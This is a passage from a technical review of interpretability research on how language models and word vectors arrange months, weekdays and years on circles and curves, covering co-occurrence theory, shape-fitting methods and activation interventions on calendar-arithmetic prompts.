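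They also computed the inner product of every pair of month vectors and arranged the results in a 12-by-12 table. In both the word vectors and a large language model, this table is close to circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping around to the start. The inner product of two months therefore depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, with December and January as close as June and July. The inner products use every dimension of the vectors, so they are better evidence of a circle than a plot of two chosen dimensions.

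"May" makes the circle of months somewhat less regular because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of one of their plots. In the language model, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

Gupta and colleagues found the weekday circle again in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day over many sentences, then searched for the shortest round trip through the seven averages, measuring distances in the full activation space. For every circle they fitted, the shortest of the 360 possible round trips (ignoring direction and starting point) followed calendar order.

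The circle is much harder to see in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts ending in a weekday and projected Llama's activations at that last word onto the weekday plane. In units of the circle's radius, the points for a single day were scattered over a radius of 0.65, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one ending in each weekday, and subtracted the average of the seven, which removes the shift that the surrounding text gives to all seven days. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared in calendar order.

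The circle is clearest at the weekday token itself. In the tokens that follow, its radius is about a tenth as large.

### Circle, loop or open curve?

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's reconstructed activations for weekdays and months on three principal components instead of two. They first scaled each activation to length 1, which removes the intensity. Both loops look circular in the first two components but bend up and down along the third. "Circle" is therefore a fair description of the order and of the two-dimensional view, but not of the full shape.

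A bent loop can still represent distances in time accurately, if one measures along it. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby items, the cosine is some smooth decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the concepts. Since g(0) = 1, the right-hand side is roughly −2g′(0)d² when d is small, and so

‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

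Each small step along the curve is then proportional to the step in time. These steps add up, so the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the time it covers, however the curve bends. The cosine between two distant items need not follow any such rule.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the 365 dates from "1st January" to "31st December", using an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into a single vector. They linked each date to its nearest neighbours, measured the shortest route through these links between every two dates, and compared it with the number of days between them, counting round the end of the year where that was shorter. The correlation was 0.97, but it is this high only when the vectors are first reduced to a few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are only noise, since dates resemble each other in more ways than by season.

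GPT-2 represents the years of the 20th century in a ring-like arrangement much like that of the weekdays, although 1999 does not lead back to 1900, so such an arrangement does not by itself show that a sequence is cyclic. Modell and colleagues found that the years follow a single curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the curve is open and recent years are further apart. The spacing fits the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose the scale after seeing that even spacing did not fit, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

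Ordered items often look like a loop under PCA, whether or not the sequence repeats. If one component rises steadily along the sequence while another is high at both ends and low in the middle, the plot is a U, and a little more curvature brings its ends close together. Karkada and colleagues showed that for years in word vectors, each principal component is a wave with its own frequency, so plotting any two of them against each other gives a similar curve.

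Checking whether the first and last items are neighbours is more informative than checking whether the plot looks round. The weekdays do form a closed loop, since Sunday is about as far from Monday as any other day is from the next.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the question into a competition between shapes. Each candidate shape specifies how far apart any two items should be. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and δ is the difference between two of them, then

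- on a circle, the distance is 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))
- on a semicircle, it is 2 sin(πδ/2)
- on a line, it is δ
- in separate clusters, it is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters.

The circle puts New Year's Eve next to New Year's Day, and the semicircle puts them as far apart as possible. For each shape, the method finds the linear projection W of the activations into three dimensions that best reproduces these distances. It then measures the error, or "stress", on examples that it did not use for fitting:

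stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of examples, xᵢ is the activation for example i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance the shape requires between examples i and j. The best-fitting shape is the one with the lowest stress. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes in five instruction-tuned models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and included a question about which of them fitted some description.

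| Time expression in the prompt | Question | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the year | Who did it first? | Circle in all five models |
| Dates of the year | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters in all five |
| Events of the 20th century | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle in all five |
| Times of day | Who did it last? | Circle in four, semicircle in one |
| How often something happens | Who does it more often? | Line with logarithmic spacing in all five |

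These results agree with the other evidence that dates form a circle and years do not. They also show that a model can arrange dates in other shapes, depending on the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the representations of dates form a circle at the date's position in the prompt, but if the question is about seasons, they form clusters by the end of the prompt.

The margins were often small. Repeated cross-validation could not separate all of the leading shapes, so Tiblias and colleagues had to resample the results 500 times to get a clear winner for each task. Close scores are not very surprising, since activations have thousands of dimensions and different linear projections can pick out different shapes from the same points. However, when Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels in one task, the fit became far worse, so the method does not fit every labelling equally well. The winner is only the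 best of seven candidates, and they suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

### A circle of unrelated words

Jamie Simon bet his friend and former labmate Karkada a beer that a circle like that of the months could arise by chance. To win, Simon had to find ten words with no apparent connection whose word2vec vectors form a convincing circle (Simon 2026, *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics*).

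The vocabulary had 25,000 words, which gives about 3 × 10³⁷ possible sets of ten. Simon guessed that about one random set in 3¹⁰, or 59,000, looks decently circular. Drawing tens of thousands of random sets and keeping the best gave a borderline result. A step-by-step search, which repeatedly replaced the worst word with the best available one, did better. It worked best when Simon scored sets by how closely their table of inner products matched a circulant one, rather than by how round the plot looked. After an afternoon's work, Simon had ten unrelated words that formed a clear circle and whose table was very close to circulant.

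So a round plot or a circulant table does not prove that a cycle is meaningful when someone has searched for it. However, the inner products in the chance circle varied less than half as strongly as those of the months, and Simon could not make them match. Simon also doubts that such a search would work for about 50 words, let alone for the hundreds of calendar years that Karkada and colleagues examined.

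A more basic difference is that Simon chose the words to fit the shape, whereas the calendar fixes the words and their order in advance. Twelve points can be arranged around a loop in 19,958,400 orders. Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,500 clusters, with a few plots for each, which is far too few to expect the months to fall into calendar order by chance. The weekdays have only 360 possible orders, so a single plot would be weaker evidence. But the same order has appeared in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama, and an accidental order would be unlikely to recur across models.

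The risk is greater for software that searches for features automatically. Simon concludes that a program searching for a particular low-dimensional shape will find false examples unless the shape involves enough points or other constraints to make a chance match unlikely.

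## Theory of origin: how word statistics produce circles and parallelograms

In ordinary text, how often two months occur near each other depends almost entirely on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from this property. A circle derived from a known property of text is much less likely to be an accident than one found by searching. The same kind of calculation gives parallelograms when words differ in independent yes-or-no properties, such as royal or not and female or not.

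### The matrix behind word vectors

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that two nearby words, drawn at random from a corpus, are i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry is 0.67 for two words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, and −0.67 for two that appear together half as often as chance would predict. Unless the association is very strong, the entry is close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), which is 0.69 in the first example.

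Training word2vec comes close to factoring M*, that is, to finding vectors whose inner products reproduce its entries. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors, which are the vectors that the matrix only stretches or flips. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue. If φ_μ is the μ-th eigenvector and λ_μ its eigenvalue, then coordinate μ of the vector for word i is

wᵢ(μ) = φ_μ(i) √|λ_μ|

Word vectors with d dimensions keep only the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If d is large enough and no eigenvalue is negative, the inner product of any two word vectors equals their entry in M*. The 12-by-12 block of M* for the months then determines every distance between the month vectors, and so their arrangement except for its orientation.

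### From equal intervals to circles

Number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that the entry for two months is C(a), where a is the interval between them, counted round the year. The block is then circulant. To find its eigenvectors, try a wave that goes round k times a year, with the value cos(30°kn) at month n. Multiplying it by the block gives, at month n,

Σₐ C(a) cos(30°k(n + a)) = cos(30°kn) Σₐ C(a) cos(30°ka) − sin(30°kn) Σₐ C(a) sin(30°ka)

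The sums run over the twelve intervals. The last sum is zero, because C is the same forwards and backwards while the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave multiplied by a number:

λₖ = Σₐ C(a) cos(30°ka)

The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the same steps show that the sine wave is another, with the same eigenvalue. Put into the embedding formula, the pair gives month n the coordinates

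√(λₖ/6) · (cos(30°kn), sin(30°kn))

which lie on a circle. There is one such circle for each k from 1 to 5. For k = 0 the wave is constant and PCA removes it, and for k = 6 it alternates between two values and fills a single coordinate. That makes eleven dimensions, the most that twelve centred points can span.

The waves are the same for every function C that depends only on the interval. C affects only the sizes of the circles. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval. They give the year a length of 2, so that one month is 1/6, and model the association as

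C(Δ) = Σₘ exp(−|Δ + 2m| / σ)

The sum over m is there because "January" near "April" may refer to the same year, the next or the one before. The parameter σ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37% of its value. For a cycle with many closely spaced points, the radius of circle k is proportional to

aₖ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²k²) )

Take σ = 0.5, or three months, as an example. Then a₁ = √(1/3.47) = 0.537 and a₂ = √(1/10.87) = 0.303. The exact formula for twelve points, with q = exp(−1/(6σ)) as the fall per month, is

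aₖ = √( (1 − q²) / (6(1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²)) )

and gives 0.546 and 0.319. The table applies the exact formula to all the waves, still with σ = 0.5.

| Cycles per year (k) | Effect of moving on one month | Size relative to the first circle | Share of the variance between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn of 30° | 1 | 55.9% |
| 2 | turn of 60° | 0.58 | 19.1% |
| 3 | turn of 90° | 0.42 | 10.1% |
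| 4 | turn of 120° | 0.35 | 6.8% |
| 5 | turn of 150° | 0.31 | 5.5% |
| 6 | change of sign | 0.21 | 2.6% |

The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the first two principal components show the months in calendar order. But in this example, those two components leave out 44% of the variance.

### What the faster waves do

In the second plane, the months go round a circle twice a year, so January and July fall on the same point. A three-dimensional plot usually adds one coordinate from this plane to the main circle. That coordinate rises and falls twice over the year, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. This accounts for the bent loops that Modell and colleagues plotted for Mistral.

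Moving forward one month rotates the first plane by 30°, the second by 60° and so on, and changes the sign of the last coordinate. Together these changes form an orthogonal map, a linear map that preserves all lengths and distances. The seven weekdays have three planes, which rotate by 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3° per day, and no leftover coordinate, so "the next day" is a pure rotation in six dimensions.

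An orthogonal map exists only if a reordering of the months preserves every distance, whereas an affine map exists for any reordering. The calendar shift preserves every distance because the intervals in the text are equal.

The faster waves also help a linear probe read off the month's number, which rises steadily from 1 to 12 and then drops back to 1, forming a sawtooth. A sum of waves of increasing frequency approximates this shape, which no single wave has. Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks at least about as fast as one over the number of components it can use. So a probe that recovers month numbers well isn't evidence that the months lie along a line.

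However, the slowest wave does not always come first. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. In the largest plane, each semitone is a turn of 150°, so chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart end up only 30° from each other, which produces the "circle of fifths" of music theory. Notes next to each other on the keyboard are far apart on this circle, because its order reflects which chords Bach used close together. If writers mentioned each month mostly alongside the one five months later, the largest circle of months would be out of calendar order too.

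### Sequences with ends

How often two years between 1700 and 2020 co-occur also depends on the interval between them, but 2020 is not next to 1700. The matrix has constant diagonals but is not circulant, because its rows do not wrap around. If its entries fall off exponentially with the interval, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines (with the cosines shifted to average zero), but they do not complete a whole number of cycles over the range.

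Let x run from −1 at the start of the sequence to 1 at the end. On a closed cycle, the first two coordinates are sin(πx) and cos(πx), which have the same values at both ends, so the curve closes. On an open sequence, Karkada and colleagues show that the first coordinate follows sin(k₁x), where k₁ satisfies

tan k₁ = −σk₁

For σ = 0.5 this gives k₁ = 2.29, which is less than π, so the wave does not return to its starting value. The second coordinate follows a cosine with k₂ = 3.47, slightly faster than on the closed cycle. The curve is a horseshoe that starts at (−0.45, −0.41), passes through (0, 0.53) halfway and ends at (0.45, −0.41). Adding faster waves gives it ripples.

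Researchers see this open, ring-like curve when they plot the years. Word vectors from Wikipedia follow the predicted curve closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Articles about the wars mention those years together unusually often, so the association between them no longer depends only on how far apart they are.

### How well real text fits

Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occur within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, giving nearer words more weight. They computed the word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M*. If the block of M* for the months is circulant, circles in these vectors follow almost automatically, so it is more informative to ask whether real text has this symmetry and whether models trained in other ways share the geometry.

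The months have this property, to a good approximation. The exponential curve fits every association except that of a month with itself, and an error there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue without changing the eigenvectors or their order. M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the inner products of the word vectors match a modified matrix in which the negative eigenvalues are treated as positive. That matrix is also close to circulant for the months, but the theory predicts only the relative sizes of the circles and usually misses their absolute size.

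Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, is a harder test because its training does not factor such a matrix. Its activations for the months still closely match the predicted circle and inner products. Its activations for the years match the predictions less closely. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because of their shared digits, not the interval between them.

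Storan and colleagues repeated the test for months on text8, a sample of Wikipedia with only 17 million tokens. They replaced each entry of the month matrix with the average for its interval, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original entries (R² = 0.87). The median step from one month to the next was 31° in the first plane and 66° in the second, compared with 30° and 60° under exact symmetry. Exact symmetry would also make the two eigenvalues of each plane equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59 in the first plane, so the circle is somewhat flattened, and 0.88 and 0.76 in the second.

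To compare the vectors with the theory month by month, the researchers rotated each predicted circle to the angle of best fit and measured the cosine between predicted and actual positions over both planes. The mean was 0.96. With the month labels shuffled it was 0.35, which is above zero because the fitting step produces some agreement even for random orders. "May" occurred about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb, so the researchers kept only its occurrences next to a number or another month. Without this filter the mean cosine was 0.90.

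These tests cover months, dates and years. The derivation applies equally to weekdays, but neither group reports the corresponding measurement for them.

### The circle survives without the month pairs

To test whether the circle depends on how often months occur together, Karkada and colleagues removed that information. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months. This makes all 144 entries in the months' block of the matrix zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the block's original entries.

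The information survives in the months' associations with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. December and January therefore keep similar company even if they never meet. To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a latent variable, one that influences the text without appearing in the counts. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its frequency varies around the year as

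P(i | t) = Pᵢ [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is the same hump-shaped curve for every word, with an average of zero. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is the average product of the two words' seasonal curves. It depends only on the interval between their peaks. The symmetry that the derivation of the circle had to assume is now a consequence of words having seasons.

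It also extends to every seasonal word in the vocabulary. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of such words, while deleting the month pairs always changes the same 144 entries. In a large vocabulary, the change is therefore too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. This depends on keeping fewer dimensions than words, since vectors with unlimited dimensions could also reproduce the deleted entries.

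A small version of the experiment supports this explanation. With the month pairs still set to zero, a matrix of the twelve months and just ten strongly seasonal words recovered the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead did not recover it. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by their similarity to the month vectors, so their success is unsurprising, but it shows how little outside information is needed to produce the circle.

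### Circles from a shortage of dimensions

Superposition relies on nearly perpendicular directions to keep interference between features small, so it is odd that neighbouring months on the circle are only 30° apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can be useful when features tend to occur together.

They divided Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. This gives a list f of ones and zeros. An autoencoder compressed the list to m numbers and tried to reconstruct it. Before a final step that sets negative values to zero, its estimate for word i is

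‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction for word i and bᵢ a constant. The middle term is the interference. If words occurred independently, it would be noise. But a chunk that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive contribution from one to the other improves the estimate on average. If a chunk mentions all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, because the directions lie all the way round a circle.

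With m = 1,000, the month directions formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they occur with. As m increased, the circle disappeared and the months' directions became almost perpendicular to one another. The change is clearer in artificial data with twelve cyclically correlated features. The same kind of autoencoder arranged these features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and along twelve separate directions when it had twelve.

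This result is compatible with Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle, which assumes plenty of dimensions, because the two kinds of vectors are trained to do different things. Word vectors have to reproduce associations between words, and the circle is part of those associations however many dimensions there are. An autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, which it can do perfectly with separate directions if there is room for them. Prieto and colleagues also found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours shared structure even when dimensions are less scarce. Language models have thousands of dimensions but must represent far more things than that, so the crowded case seems more relevant to them, although the experiment does not settle this.

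They also describe circles that arise from a task rather than from word statistics. A small network trained on modular addition places the numbers on circles even when no two numbers are correlated in the data, because sines and cosines are useful for the task. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions of its number vectors left the accuracy at 94%, and removing them reduced it to 3%. A circle in a language model could in principle come from text statistics, the demands of a task, or both. The month circle in word vectors shows that text statistics alone can produce a circle, but it does not rule out a contribution from the task in a larger model.

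### Parallelograms from independent attributes

The same matrix produces parallelograms when it has a different structure. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of attributes αₖ, such as royal or not and female or not, each with the value +1 or −1. Each attribute independently affects which other words the word appears with. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, sharing attribute k multiplies the chance that two words appear together by 1 + sₖ, where sₖ is the strength of the attribute, and differing in it multiplies the chance by 1 − sₖ.

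Taking the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum:

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αₖ(i) αₖ(j), with γₖ = ½ log((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ))

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors whose coordinates are √γₖ αₖ. The word vector is therefore simply the list of attributes, each scaled by its strength. If r and g are the scaled strengths of royalty and gender, then

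- man = (−r, −g)
- woman = (−r, g)
- king = (r, −g)
- queen = (r, g)

Going from "man" to "woman" adds (0, 2g), and so does going from "king" to "queen". The parallelogram is exact, whatever the strengths.

The parallelogram depends on taking the logarithm. Without it, the expanded product includes a term for the combination of royalty and gender. This term adds a coordinate that is positive for "man" and "queen" and negative for "woman" and "king", so the offset from "man" to "woman" no longer matches the offset from "king" to "queen". On Wikipedia text, vectors based on the logarithm did better at analogies than vectors based on the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

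Parallelograms also persist when some of the data behind them is removed. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences of all the word pairs in a family of analogies, accuracy on that family fell only slightly. The explanation is the same as for the months. Gender affects which words a great many other words appear with, and the deleted pairs make up a tiny part of the co-occurrence matrix.

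### Where the parallelogram model applies

In the attribute model, an attribute with two values allows one step, from −1 to +1, which can then only be reversed. Repeating a step along a cyclic variable, such as the day of the week, eventually returns to the start. A fixed nonzero offset cannot represent that step, because repeated copies of it never add up to zero, so the shifts are rotations instead. The same process therefore produces offsets or circles, depending on how the set of words is structured. The parallelogram model applies when a relation changes an independent attribute, but not to shifts along a cyclic sequence.

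The same word can take part in both kinds of relation. Karkada and colleagues combined the two models by giving every word a season and a set of attributes, which independently affect which words appear near it. The PMI matrix then splits into a seasonal part and an attribute part, which occupy perpendicular subspaces. Changing an attribute adds the same vector at every point of the cycle, while moving along the cycle rotates the seasonal part and leaves the attribute part unchanged. If weekdays behave like this, an offset can work for "Monday is to Mondays as Thursday is to Thursdays" but not for "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to Friday", which requires a rotation.

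Real vocabularies are less regular than either model. Korchinski and colleagues note that words with several meanings, such as "bank", complicate the counts, and that some attributes form hierarchies instead of varying independently. Storan and colleagues add that most families of words probably have no symmetry as clear as that of the months.

There is a larger gap between word vectors and transformers. The proofs apply to models that learn one fixed vector per word from counts of word pairs. In a transformer, a word's vector changes from layer to layer and from sentence to sentence. The vectors for months match the predicted geometry well, but there is no proof that they must. The theory also doesn't cover how a transformer uses these vectors.

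## Intervention: do models read the day from the circle?

The circle could be a by-product of word statistics that appears in the activations without the model using it. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, an earlier version of their paper on the weekday circles. They gave language models calendar problems and moved the day to another point on the circle partway through the run.

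### The Weekdays and Months tasks

A Weekdays prompt reads "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", and the model must supply the next word. Seven starting days and durations of one to seven days give 49 problems. A Months prompt reads "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Twelve starting months and durations of one to twelve months give 144.

Engels and colleagues took the day or month name with the highest output score (logit) as the model's answer and ignored all other tokens. Random guessing would therefore get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right.

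| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

These results are from 2024, on models that were small even then, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than chance, so having a circle is not enough to solve the problems. Llama and Mistral failed at the same arithmetic in plain notation, with prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", so they could not apply whatever they do with weekdays and months to bare numbers on request.

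*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. On questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", with durations of up to one full cycle, the model got 92% of the weekday problems and 82% of the month problems right, but it did poorly on explicit modular addition. Weekday accuracy fell to 41% when the question was worded as one about a deadline some days away.

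The two models made different errors in the 2024 experiment. Mistral solved 26 of the 28 weekday problems with durations of one to four days, but only 5 of the 21 with longer durations. It missed all seven problems with a duration of seven days, where the answer is the starting day. Of its 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one month too early. Llama's errors depended more on the starting day. It missed 11 of the 14 problems starting from Thursday or Friday, and 18 of its 20 wrong answers were Tuesday or Thursday.

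Mistral's near misses are consistent with both a rotation that stops slightly short and a sum that is one too low, so the errors alone do not show which method it uses.

### Finding the circle with a probe

To change a model's position on the circle, one first has to know where the circle lies. Engels and colleagues took the activation h at the day name in each prompt and reduced it to its top five principal components. If W is the matrix that does this, Wh is a list of five numbers. They then trained a "circular probe", a matrix P with two rows and five columns, to turn those five numbers into the right point on a circle of radius 1. With the days numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, the right point for day n is

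circle(n) = (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

and the probe is the matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P W h − circle(n)‖²

where the sum runs over the prompts. For months, 12 replaces 7.

Reducing the activations to five components guards against overfitting. An activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, and with only 49 prompts, a linear map from the full activation could send each prompt to any point. Five components still leave much freedom when there are only seven days to fit, so a probe that fits well is weaker evidence of a circle than the plots of the top two components.

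### Writing in another day

Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the researchers want the model to treat the day as Friday. They replace the activation at "Monday", in one layer, with

h* = h̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(m) − P W h̄)

Here m is the number of the new day (4 for Friday), and h̄ is the average activation at the day name over all prompts in the task. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, finds the smallest change to the five components that produces the required change on the circle. Wᵀ converts that change back into a full activation. The printed formula omits PW from the last term, but without it the two vectors in the bracket have different lengths and cannot be subtracted. Applying the probe to h* gives exactly the point for Friday.

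The model then completes the rest of the run as usual. If it takes the day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues measured this effect as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. A difference of −1 means the new answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the original.

They tried every other day in every weekday problem, which makes 49 × 6 = 294 interventions at each layer, and every other month in every month problem, which makes 144 × 11 = 1,584. They compared the results with three baselines:

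- replacing the whole activation at the day name with the one from a prompt that really contains the new day
- replacing only the top five principal components in this way, and leaving the rest of the activation alone
- replacing the whole activation with the average h̄, which removes the old day without supplying a new one.

Replacing the whole activation gives a practical upper limit on the intervention's effect, since it supplies everything the model stores about the new day at that token and layer. Even this cannot always produce the right answer, because the models often fail on unaltered prompts.

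In the early layers of both models, on both tasks, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. Engels and colleagues concluded on their conference poster that the circle is causal.

The effect disappears in later layers. In experiments on 40 pairs of prompts, Engels and colleagues replaced attention and MLP outputs and found that layers 15 to 17 copy the day from its own token to the last token of the prompt, "is". Changing the day's own token after those layers no longer affects the answer. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B with a different intervention. Moving the weekday token to another day produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but by layer 22 it never did.

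The 96% error bars that Engels and colleagues report are probably too narrow. The formula for h* does not include the original activation h, so every prompt receives the same activation for a given new day. Replacing the day with Friday therefore makes "two days from Monday" and "two days from Tuesday" almost the same run. The 294 weekday results at a layer come from only 49 substantially different combinations of duration and new day, but the error bars are calculated as if all 294 were independent. This does not undermine the main finding, but it makes small differences between methods less certain.

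### Sweeping the angle and the radius

All of these interventions place the day at one of the seven expected points. Engels and colleagues also tried the space around them by replacing circle(m) in the formula with

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

The researchers tested positions on the circle's plane in layer 5 of Mistral, using 100 angles θ and 21 radii r, from the centre of the circle to twice its normal radius. For durations of two, three, four and five days, they recorded which day had the highest logit at each position.

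Moving around the centre of the circle changed the model's answer from one day to the next, while moving straight outwards mostly left it unchanged. The answer therefore depends mostly on the angle, which neither Cartesian coordinate determines by itself. This supports treating the circle as a single two-dimensional feature.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Mistral must calculate an angle, however. Suppose a later layer has one direction for each day and picks the day whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation. If day n lies at angle θₙ, its inner product with the point at (r, θ) is

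r cos(θ − θₙ)

The radius r multiplies all seven scores equally, so the day with the nearest angle has the highest score at every radius. Seven linear detectors would therefore divide the plane into the same wedges.

### The same test with the SAE's plane

The circular probe is trained on the same labels that the intervention is meant to change, which is a weakness. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering SAE dictionary vectors. That search used neither the weekday problems nor the order of the days.

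The activations from the Weekdays task already form a circle in the SAE's plane, so the probe only had to match points to days, and within two dimensions it has just four adjustable numbers. Changing the day in this plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. The new answer typically became about 7 times as likely as the original with the SAE's plane, and 13 times with the ordinary probe.

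The SAE's plane did much better than the ordinary probe when both were taken from layer 8 and applied at layer 6. The ordinary probe gave a difference of 0.029, so the original and new answers were about equally likely, while the SAE's plane gave −2.32. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a plane that later layers use should be roughly the same two layers away. The ordinary probe probably relied partly on directions that happened to track the day in 49 similar prompts at one layer. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have found the more "true" feature, or at least the more robust one.

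This experiment also addresses the objection that the main intervention might work even if the days did not lie on a circle. Suppose each day had its own direction, at right angles to the others. Given enough dimensions, a probe could map the seven directions to a heptagon, in calendar order or any other. Writing in Friday's point would then add the seven directions in proportion to the cosines of their angles from Friday on the heptagon: 1 for Friday, 0.62 for each neighbour, −0.22 for the next two days and −0.90 for the two furthest. Friday has the largest weight, so the model might well answer as if the day were Friday, even if the heptagon were in alphabetical order.

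None of the three baselines rules this out. A probe trained on a scrambled week would have been a useful fourth baseline. But the objection is weak for the SAE's plane, because the days formed a circle there before anyone fitted a probe.

### What averaging the other dimensions does to the claim

The intervention changes the circle and also replaces everything else in the activation at the day name with an average over the task. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest so that a second copy of the old day elsewhere in the activation could not counteract the new one.

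Averaging removes the conflict, but it also limits what the experiment can show. When nothing else in the activation at that token indicates a day, the position on the circle is sufficient to determine the answer. The experiment does not show that the circle is necessary, or how much the model relies on it in an ordinary run, when any other copies of the day are still present.

The comparison with the five principal components suggests that such copies exist. Those components contain the probe's plane, so replacing all five should change the circle and other features too. This usually had a weaker effect than the circle intervention, probably because the rest of the activation still carried the old day. The two methods write in different values, and only the circle intervention erases the rest of the activation, so its better score does not mean that the circle holds more of what the model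 uses than the five components do.

An appendix to the paper proposes a stricter definition, under which a subspace represents something if replacing only that part of the activation with its value from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. Engels and colleagues did not adopt this as their main definition of a feature because it depends on a particular set of prompts, which makes it unsuitable for an open-ended search. But it describes well the experiment that would show whether the circle outweighs the rest of the activation.

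To turn Monday into Friday, Gupta and colleagues add the difference between the average activations for the two days and leave the rest of the activation in place. This is closer to an ordinary run than the method of Engels and colleagues, which isolates the weekday plane but erases the rest of the activation by averaging. Gupta and colleagues' success rate of about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B shows that the effect of changing the day does not depend on this averaging. However, the difference they add includes every dimension in which the two averages differ, not only the weekday plane.

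Averaging does strengthen the claim in one way. If the weekdays also have the faster circles that the theory based on word statistics predicts, the intervention largely removes them. Intervening in the early layers of Mistral and Llama still produced nearly the whole effect, so the slow circle in calendar order is enough to identify the day.

### Reading the circle and rotating along it

The interventions are good evidence that Mistral and Llama can read the day from its angle on the circle. Engels and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, where they describe the circles as "indeed the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks". The experiments do not support the conclusion that the models solve the problems by moving the day around the circle.

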